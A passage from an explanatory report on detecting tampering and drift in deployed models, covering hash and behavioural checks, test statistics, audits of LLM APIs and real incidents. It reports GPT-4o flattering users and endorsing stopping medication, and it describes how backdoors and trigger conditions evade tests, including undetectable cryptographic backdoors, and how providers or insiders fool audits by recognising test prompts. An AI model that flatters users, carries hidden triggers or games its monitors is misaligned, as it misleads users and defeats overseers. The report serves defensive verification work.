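| File hashes | Weights and feature code | Weights and adapters, if the bank holds them, and the files that split text into tokens |
| Configuration | The 0.80 threshold, software versions | Model version, sampling settings, permitted tools |
| Instructions | None | The exact system prompt |
| Test inputs | Past payments with known outcomes | Prompts, documents and emails |
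| Results | The score for each payment | Several answers to each prompt |
| Normal variation | Differences between repeated runs | The same, across days and servers |

The last row shows which differences the bank can ignore. If repeated runs of the approved assistant score between 94.2% and 95.8%, a later score of 94.5% does not indicate tampering.

OWASP recommends recording checksums of a model's weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at every update. It also recommends checking agents' system prompts against their approved versions while the agents are running. Different people should write, review and deploy the prompts, so that one bribed employee can't change both a prompt and its approved version.

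### Hash checks and behavioural checks

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 produces a completely different hash if one weight in a file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash. The bank's software can hash each file before loading it and refuse to start if the hash differs from the baseline. This detects any change to the file, including one that adds a backdoor whose trigger no tester would guess.

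A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. If the supplier planted a backdoor before the bank approved the model, the backdoored file will pass every hash check. A different hash doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed, since saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. Hashing the files also misses components stored elsewhere. OWASP gives the example of image datasets that are lists of web links. Somebody can replace the pictures behind the links without changing the list's hash, so the developer has to hash each picture as well.

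The bank also has to compute the hash itself. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer, here the bank, whose model runs on a cloud provider's servers. A dishonest provider can return the original file, or its hash, and still answer queries with a different model. A supplier's digital signature has the same limit, because it proves who published a file but not which file a remote server is running.

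A behavioural check needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a remote service, but it covers only a sample of inputs. If a bank tests 1,000 randomly chosen payments and all get the same answers as before, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such payments would get a different one. At 100,000 payments a day, that could still mean about 300 changed decisions daily. The test provides even less assurance about unusual inputs, such as those that contain a hidden trigger.

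### Choosing, protecting and scheduling the tests

The bank should first test for the failures that would cost it most. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier handles rare events like fraud, so these events need their own test set. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the share of fraud that the classifier catches falls from 90% to 80%. A separate set of 86 known frauds would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while a random sample would need about 8,600 payments to include that many frauds. The attacks described in earlier sections, such as split transfers for the classifier and emails with planted instructions for the assistant, also need their own test sets.

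OWASP advises storing test data separately from the training data and the model, so that an intruder who reaches one doesn't automatically reach the other. An intruder who can edit the expected answers can make a corrupted model pass, and one who can only read the tests can still train the model to behave well on them. Honest developers cause a similar problem if they keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests.

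A sensible arrangement is to keep one private test set fixed for long-term comparison and replace another regularly. New payments may be harder or easier for a model than the old ones, so the bank should run the approved model on them as well. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by harder payments will look like a decline in the model.

OWASP recommends testing after training, retraining or fine-tuning, before every deployment, and periodically during operation if the remaining risk justifies it. Tests before deployment can catch a poisoned model before it decides any payments. If tests run daily during operation, a corrupted model may run for up to a day before the next test, and longer if that test misses it. Changes to the threshold, system prompt or serving software should also trigger a test, even though the weights stay the same. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an approval gate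 before release that combines automatic evaluations with human review.

The bank should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. The responses OWASP lists range from investigating the cause to switching the system off, and include limiting it to low-risk tasks, adding human review and returning to an earlier version. If the fraud classifier scores poorly once, the bank might test it again on new payments. After a confirmed fall of two points, it might send more payments to staff while engineers restore the previous version. If the model's hash has changed and no authorised release explains the change, the bank should prevent the model from loading.

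Rollback helps only if the earlier version is sound. If a gang has been feeding undisputed payments into the training data for six months, last month's model has learned from them too. The bank therefore needs to keep several old versions, with the training data for each.

### How many tests the bank needs

Suppose the approved assistant handles 95% of requests correctly, and the bank wants to know if this falls to 93%. It accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall when it is real. If many earlier tests have established the 95% precisely, the number of new tests is approximately:

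n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.93, n is about 1,030. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, split equally between apparent falls and apparent rises, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. An unchanged assistant makes about 52 mistakes in 1,030 tests, and the bank raises the alarm at 66 or more.

If the bank knows the baseline only from a sample of the same size, chance affects both figures, and it needs more tests:

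n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

This gives about 2,210 tests on each side. A much smaller test set can easily miss the fall to 93%. With 100 tests and an alarm at ten or more mistakes, the bank would detect it only about one time in six.

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 a year (365 × 0.05), and staff who have investigated that many may not take the next alarm seriously. Testing more measures makes this worse. If the bank tests 20 independent measures daily, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 64% of days.

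With a stricter threshold, the bank could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, but it would need about 2,700 tests a day to keep the same power. It could instead confirm each alarm with a fresh sample. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% a day, so this would happen about once a year. The chance of detecting a real fall on a given day would drop from 80% to 64%, but the bank would have another chance to detect a lasting fall the next day.

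### Paired and sequential tests

The figures so far assume that every sample contains new inputs. A paired test gives the same inputs to the approved model and the current one and looks only at the answers that changed. Suppose the approved assistant gets 950 of 1,000 requests right and the current one 930. Of the answers that changed, 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, computes:

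(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

This is well above the 1.96 needed for an alarm. If the two scores had come from different sets of 1,000 requests, the figure would be 1.9, just too low for an alarm. Pairing removes the chance that one sample contained harder requests. If answers change at these rates, about 780 paired inputs give the same statistical power as two separate sets of 2,210.

The bank should also look at the total number of changed answers. If 30 answers had become wrong and 30 had become right, accuracy would be the same and the formula would give zero, but 60 changed answers from a model that nobody was supposed to have altered would still need an explanation.

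A sequential test saves work in another way, by allowing the bank to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Staff can't simply check an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first alarming result, because each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running total of how much better the results fit 93% accuracy than 95%:

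- each wrong answer adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336;
- each right answer adds ln(0.93/0.95), or −0.021.

The bank raises an alarm if the total reaches 3.47 and accepts the model if it falls to −1.58. These limits give 80% power and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which matches the 1,030-test design's false-alarm rate for falls in accuracy. The sequential test needs about 430 inputs on average if accuracy is still 95% and about 650 if it has fallen to 93%.

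To monitor indefinitely, the bank can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds the same numbers but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so earlier good results can't offset a recent fall in accuracy. With 100 fresh requests a day and an alarm threshold of 4.9, false alarms occur roughly once a year. CUSUM detects a lasting fall to 93% accuracy after about ten days on average, and a collapse to 50% after only about 31 requests.

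### Sensitive samples

A bank that pays a cloud provider for every query wants each test to reveal as much as possible about whether the model has changed. Most ordinary inputs reveal little because the model classifies them with high confidence. In a simple logistic classifier with score s, a small change to the weight of feature xᵢ moves the score by s(1 − s)·xᵢ times that change. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. For features of the same size, an input scored 0.5 is about 25 times as sensitive to a changed weight as one scored 0.99.

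He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, search for such inputs in image classifiers. They measure the sensitivity of an image x by how strongly the outputs f respond to the weights W:

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

The method starts with an ordinary image and changes its pixels in small steps that increase S, stopping before the image looks unusual. The procedure resembles PGD, but it looks for an image for which the model's output will change when someone alters the weights. W contains only the last layer's weights, which all the tested attacks had to modify.

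One image isn't always enough to detect a change to the model, because if a neuron's output is zero for that image, changing the weights it feeds into has no effect on the result. He, Zhang and Lee therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one face-recognition model, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

*VerIDeep* reports how often the images revealed a changed model when the service returned only its top label:

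| Change to the model | One image | Two images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images revealed the stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. The result in the first row is especially useful because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. Planting the backdoor altered weights that also affect other images, which changed the model's answers to the sensitive images. But this method detects only backdoors planted after the bank computed its baseline answers.

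There were no false alarms, because these networks always gave the same output for the same input. The method can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the bank needs a new set of images for every release. It also works less well against a provider who expects it. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can often recognise sensitive samples and answer them from a saved copy of the original model. Ordinary images are harder to recognise, and in the same experiments altered models labelled them differently from the original in 7.1% of tests.

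### When the same input gives different outputs

Language models often answer the same prompt differently because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Switching off sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of additions can therefore change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change when the model runs on a different chip or serves a different number of simultaneous users. If two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

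The bank therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Suppose the approved assistant, asked about a payment, looks it up in 90% of runs and asks the customer for details in the other 10%. Later the split is 70% to 30%. Two runs of the approved version choose the same action 82% of the time, two runs of the later version 58%, and one run of each 66%. A measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), here in its squared form, combines these figures:

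0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08

The result would be zero if the two versions behaved identically. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this measure to an agent's choice of tools. With enough samples, the measure can detect any difference in how often the agent picks each tool.

With a limited number of runs, the measured distance is rarely zero even if behaviour hasn't changed, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. One way to find out is to pool the answers from both versions, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and compute the distance between the groups. The tester raises an alarm if the original distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits.

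Two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which they have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision.

They also fine-tuned a model on computer code, with a single pass through 1,000 examples, and tested it with passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change more than half the time. Retraining a model for one task evidently changes its behaviour on others, so a test can reveal the retraining even if it doesn't cover the behaviour someone wanted to change. An accuracy test would often miss such changes because it records only whether each answer is right.

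A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, reports that the same kind of test had a power below 20%, and usually near 5%, at detecting compression in smaller models. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a power of 5% is no better than guessing. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, which can cause false alarms. The bank should therefore collect its baseline answers on the serving software it will actually use, and collect them again with the approved model whenever that software changes.

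*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester also generates answers, typically 100, on a trusted local copy of the model and checks where the service's tokens rank among the local model's probabilities. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test requires the local model's probabilities, which a bank renting a closed model can't access.

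Extra runs can't fully replace extra prompts, because an assistant that fails a prompt once will probably fail it again. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give 1,000 results. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, then by the formula used earlier for correlated voters, those results measure overall accuracy about as precisely as 180 independent tests.

### Telling drift from an attack

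After confirming a change, the bank still has to explain it. A working copy of the approved model, kept apart from the live one, helps narrow down the cause. The bank can run both models on old and recent payments and compare the results with its hashes and release records.

| Finding | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Both copies agree, but both do worse on recent payments | Changed customer habits, or thieves using evasion |
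| The copies disagree on old payments, though all hashes match | Serving software, hardware or a component without a hash |
| A hash has changed and no release explains it | Tampering, or a release that someone failed to record |
| A newly retrained model does worse on one group of payments | Poisoned or unrepresentative training data |

The tests identify the part that changed but can't show whether the change was deliberate. A new payee with hundreds of undisputed payments could be a popular shop or a gang's shell company, and both affect retraining in the same way. Investigators need access logs, the origin of the training records and facts about the payee to tell them apart. Meanwhile, the bank can limit the damage by sending the affected payments to staff, whether the cause is drift or an attack.

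The first finding in the table can come late because it depends on labels, and customers may take weeks to dispute a fraudulent payment. The bank can compare the two copies' scores without labels, so it can detect a difference the same day.

### The moving baseline

Each authorised release normally becomes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the bank accepts a new version if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version before. Ten successive releases could each lose one point and pass, taking the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 85%. Monitoring that compares a service's output with the previous week's can miss a gradual decline in the same way. An attacker who can poison a little data before each retraining could exploit such a rule.

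A fixed reference prevents this. The bank compares every release with both the previous version and the first approved one, and limits the total loss to, for example, two points. The second comparison also needs fewer tests once small losses have accumulated. With a known baseline, detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 3,900 tests, while detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes only 53. If an outside company supplies the model, the bank should save the first approved version's answers, because the company may withdraw that version.

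Fixed references go out of date. If the bank decides to hold all first payments to new payees, the old expected answers for those payments become wrong. The bank has to retire those tests, write new ones and run both the old and new models on the remaining tests. Developers under pressure to release could also retire tests just because the new model fails them, so somebody outside the development team should approve each removal and record the reason.

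## What behavioural comparison has caught and missed in deployed systems

Most companies that use a large language model reach it through a provider's application programming interface (API), so they can't hash the weights and have to judge the model by its answers. Researchers have audited such services from outside since at least 2023. Operators have also published accounts of changes that damaged their own models' behaviour, which show how long the damage can last before anyone corrects it.

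### Two versions of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In another task, which had 500 questions about how many numbers had a certain arithmetic property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues repeated their questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so chance explains little of this change.

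The fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers is weaker evidence of lost ability than it seems. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It labelled about 99% of the numbers composite. It would have scored 99.8% on the composite numbers alone and 2.4% on the primes alone, so the size of the fall depended on the mix of questions. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

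The coding measure has a similar problem. It counted a program as correct only if it ran exactly as the model wrote it, so good code failed if there was stray formatting around it. This is a fair test for a company whose software runs the code directly, but it measures programming skill poorly. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly, found mostly small shifts on common benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues summarised as under 5%.

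Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, raise another objection, that the two versions were openly separate releases. The comparison therefore shows how much an announced update can change, but not that a provider altered a model without telling anyone.

### Services checked against published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can run a copy as the baseline. Gao and colleagues did this in summer 2024 with Model Equality Testing, the test described earlier that counts matching tokens in two sets of answers. They checked 31 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Each test used 200 or 250 answers and cost less than a dollar. They ran each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if at least half the runs found a difference.

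Gao and colleagues' tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. All four endpoints from Perplexity failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Eight of the 11 failed on passages from Wikipedia, while the other three failed only on coding questions or general instructions. The researchers used those extra prompts only for the smaller models, so they may have missed similar differences in the larger ones.

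In simulations, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it detected some swaps between Llama models only about three quarters of the time. One provider, Together AI, disclosed that it compressed models, yet its endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

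An endpoint can be flagged without being worse. The measured distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their coding accuracy, partly because two models can fail the same task in different ways.

### Providers that try to avoid detection

A dishonest provider can make such audits harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or that recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model. Partial substitution is effective because the squared distance used in Model Equality Testing is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted. If one request in five goes to the cheaper model, the squared distance is 1/25 of what it would be after a complete swap.

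Ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal compressed models, which score almost as well as the originals. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, can also blame that setting for a low score. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to be harder to evade. It evaluates the test on compressed, jailbroken, fine-tuned and fully replaced models, and compares it with two older tests on three commercial APIs.

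*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to eight model configurations from three providers of shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It also used a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers to set questions. Under both methods, the "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" sold by one provider differed from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

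### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities to detect much smaller changes. They send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", request one token, and repeat this ten times for each version. For each token i, they average its log probability over the ten requests to get āᵢ, then compute the average gap between the two versions:

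S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens returned. The random splits described earlier show whether S is larger than chance would produce. The method is sensitive because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, which shifts the log probabilities slightly even when the visible answer stays the same.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, alongside Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fourth column shows the smallest share of deleted weights at which the method still reached an AUC of 0.9.

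| Method | Answers per version | AUC over all changes | Smallest deletion detected well | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made by training an adapter instead of the full model. In one model, a step of ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a step of adapter training.

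Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation from providers, it is unclear how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the monitoring missed. At least one was probably trivial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

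Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also can't identify the cause of a change, and it misses changes that affect only later parts of an answer. A provider could recognise the "x" prompt and return saved results. It could also refuse such short requests, as OpenAI began to do for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter in September 2025, though not on its own API.

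Longer tests can show what has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A one-token test might have detected a change, but would not have shown what it was.

### Accidental failures

Operators can see their own release records and serving software, so they can explain causes that outside auditors can't. The table shows how long six accidental faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted, measured from the first release to the main fix or, for GPT-4o, to the start of the rollback.

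| Fault | Released | Fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters and agrees too much | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 days |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude produces stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude drops the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | about 10 and 18 days |
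| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |

#### GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

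Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small group of users, and the results were generally good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out this contradiction in a message quoted by Fortune (2025).

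Users soon posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT supported a person's decision to stop taking medication. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous model the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that poor behaviour could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression.

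#### Claude's serving faults

The Claude faults of 2025 came from the software and hardware that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company's normal checks, which included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and initial releases to small groups, missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

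The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If the right server answers 95% of test questions correctly and a wrong one 50%, overall accuracy falls by 0.36 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 29,000 tests at the error rates the bank chose earlier. On 31 August, after an unrelated change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour. About 95 tests would then have been enough, provided they reached the same servers as customers' requests.

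Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users received a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The fault that dropped the most likely token was even less consistent, because it depended on how many requests the hardware processed together and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read to reproduce the problems.

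Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Comparing a hash of the weights with the approved hash would not have revealed any of these faults.

#### Claude Code

Similar problems recurred in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in the product around the model. The Decoder reports that in one of these, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users noticed that the tool seemed less intelligent.

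The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The blog gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report, gives the date of the repair. The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to write less.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so users complained of very different symptoms. The API and the weights were unaffected, so an outside audit that queried only the API would have found nothing wrong, however sensitive its test. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

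#### A regression that the tests did catch

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its 29 October 2026 update of GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, with the 7 October version. The new version's answers were about 12% shorter and contained less flattery, but they had more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8.

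The comparison found the decline, and OpenAI published the result but released the update anyway. The update's factual error rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so it was a regression or an improvement depending on the baseline. A test can inform a release decision, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### The deliberate change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers questions in public posts on X. Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and its replies drew public ridicule. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) dates xAI's explanation to 16 May.

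xAI required a review of prompt changes, but the person responsible had bypassed it. According to IT-Online, xAI promised extra controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, began publishing its prompts on the software site GitHub, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The team was to handle bad answers that automated systems had missed, which suggests that those systems had not caught this incident.

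According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents with Grok's prompt in 2025, of which xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. These explanations come from xAI itself, which had an interest in blaming individuals.

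Publishing the prompts lets outsiders review the changes xAI reports, but doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use. The control OWASP recommends is more direct because it compares the running prompt with its approved version. It could have raised an alarm within minutes of the edit, without querying Grok. It would fail only if the editor could also change the approved copy or disable the check.

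### What an attacker would do differently

Most of the accidental faults passed the operators' tests, even though nobody designed them to avoid detection. A deliberate change with the same effects would have passed too, so these faults are good evidence of gaps in the tests. They can't provide a detection rate for attacks, because the public learns only about faults that somebody noticed and the operator disclosed.

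The durations are also a poor guide to how long an attack would last. Users detected most of these faults because they affected many people and produced visibly bad answers. The Grok edit was deliberate but just as conspicuous. An attacker who wants money has a strong reason to avoid being noticed.

Suppose a bribed employee adds an instruction to the bank's assistant that replaces one supplier's account number with his own. If one request in 100,000 concerns that supplier, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. The customer receives a fluent answer and has no reason to complain until the supplier asks for its money.

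But the attacker can't always control the side effects. Even an instruction about one supplier can slightly alter the probabilities for unrelated prompts. Log-probability tracking could detect this if the bank ran it through the same prompt and software that its customers use. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers add the method to their own monitoring, since they can see the probabilities that most APIs withhold. However, an insider who knows the test prompts may be able to keep those answers unchanged, and an attacker who plants a backdoor can try to keep the answers unchanged on every input without the trigger.

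## Why hidden triggers escape behavioural tests

OWASP says continuous validation is typically unsuitable for finding backdoors, because test sets would not normally contain the trigger and attackers often design backdoors to pass validation. Comparing the model with the approved baseline also fails if the supplier planted the backdoor before approval.

### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

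If the bank tests its assistant on 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one request in 1,000 fails. If one in 1,000 did fail, the chance of finding no failures in the test would be (1 − 0.001)^3,000, or about 5%.

If only one request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it even once. Raising the chance to 95% takes about three million tests. These figures assume that the trigger appears in ordinary traffic. An attacker may not send it until the attack itself, in which case no sample of past requests contains it.

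Even a test that contains the trigger may miss the backdoor. The backdoored fraud classifier correctly gives a low score to a legitimate payment with the trigger, so only a fraudulent payment with the trigger would expose the fault.

Guessing the trigger is no easier. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵ five-token sequences, or about 3 × 10²³. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about ten billion years.

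Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps testers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of the trigger often activated the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token of it was enough. A tester could try 50,000 single tokens in a day. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the tester still has to choose prompts that would reveal the misbehaviour, and recognise it when it appears.

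An attacker can also make the trigger more exact by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match it. One backdoor used in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) works only if four short words appear in the right order. Adversarial training sometimes had a similar effect in the Sleeper Agents experiment.

Counting tokens is irrelevant if the trigger is a condition rather than a phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents that misbehave when the user is in a certain city, such as Reykjavik, when the network address falls in a certain range, or when the request is in a certain language or a formal style. A bank that tests only in English will never send a French request, even though such requests are not rare. Testers can easily vary the language, location and network address, so they can check many such conditions if they think of them.

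### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Better tests can't detect some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

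Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The attacker treats each input as two parts, a message m and a possible signature z, and replaces the original classifier h with:

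h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

In a CIFAR-10 image, z could occupy the lowest binary digit of each of the 3,072 values. Those bits are more than enough for a signature of 512 bits, a common length, and changing them alters each value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient program that can query both classifiers will find an input on which they differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. The backdoored classifier is therefore as accurate as the original. Examples of triggered inputs don't help a tester make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

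A tester who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The tester would know that a backdoor exists but still could not activate it. Further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and has zero gradient with respect to its weights, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

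Their second construction remains hidden even from a tester with the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Training sets the weights wᵢ but never changes the random vectors gᵢ. An honest developer draws these vectors from a normal distribution, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks normal but is built so that, for one secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer.

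Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers. However, anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k to trigger the backdoor on any input.

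Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a similar construction for another simple network. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive in a network whose layers all continue to train, as in language models. The signature construction works for any classifier, but it guarantees secrecy only against testers who query the model.

A bank can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. The random noise used in randomised smoothing, for example, would scramble a signature hidden in the lowest digits of an image's pixel values. But an attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes or add an error-correcting code, so the defence works only if the noise exceeds what the attacker prepared for.

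### What the theorem does not say about poisoning

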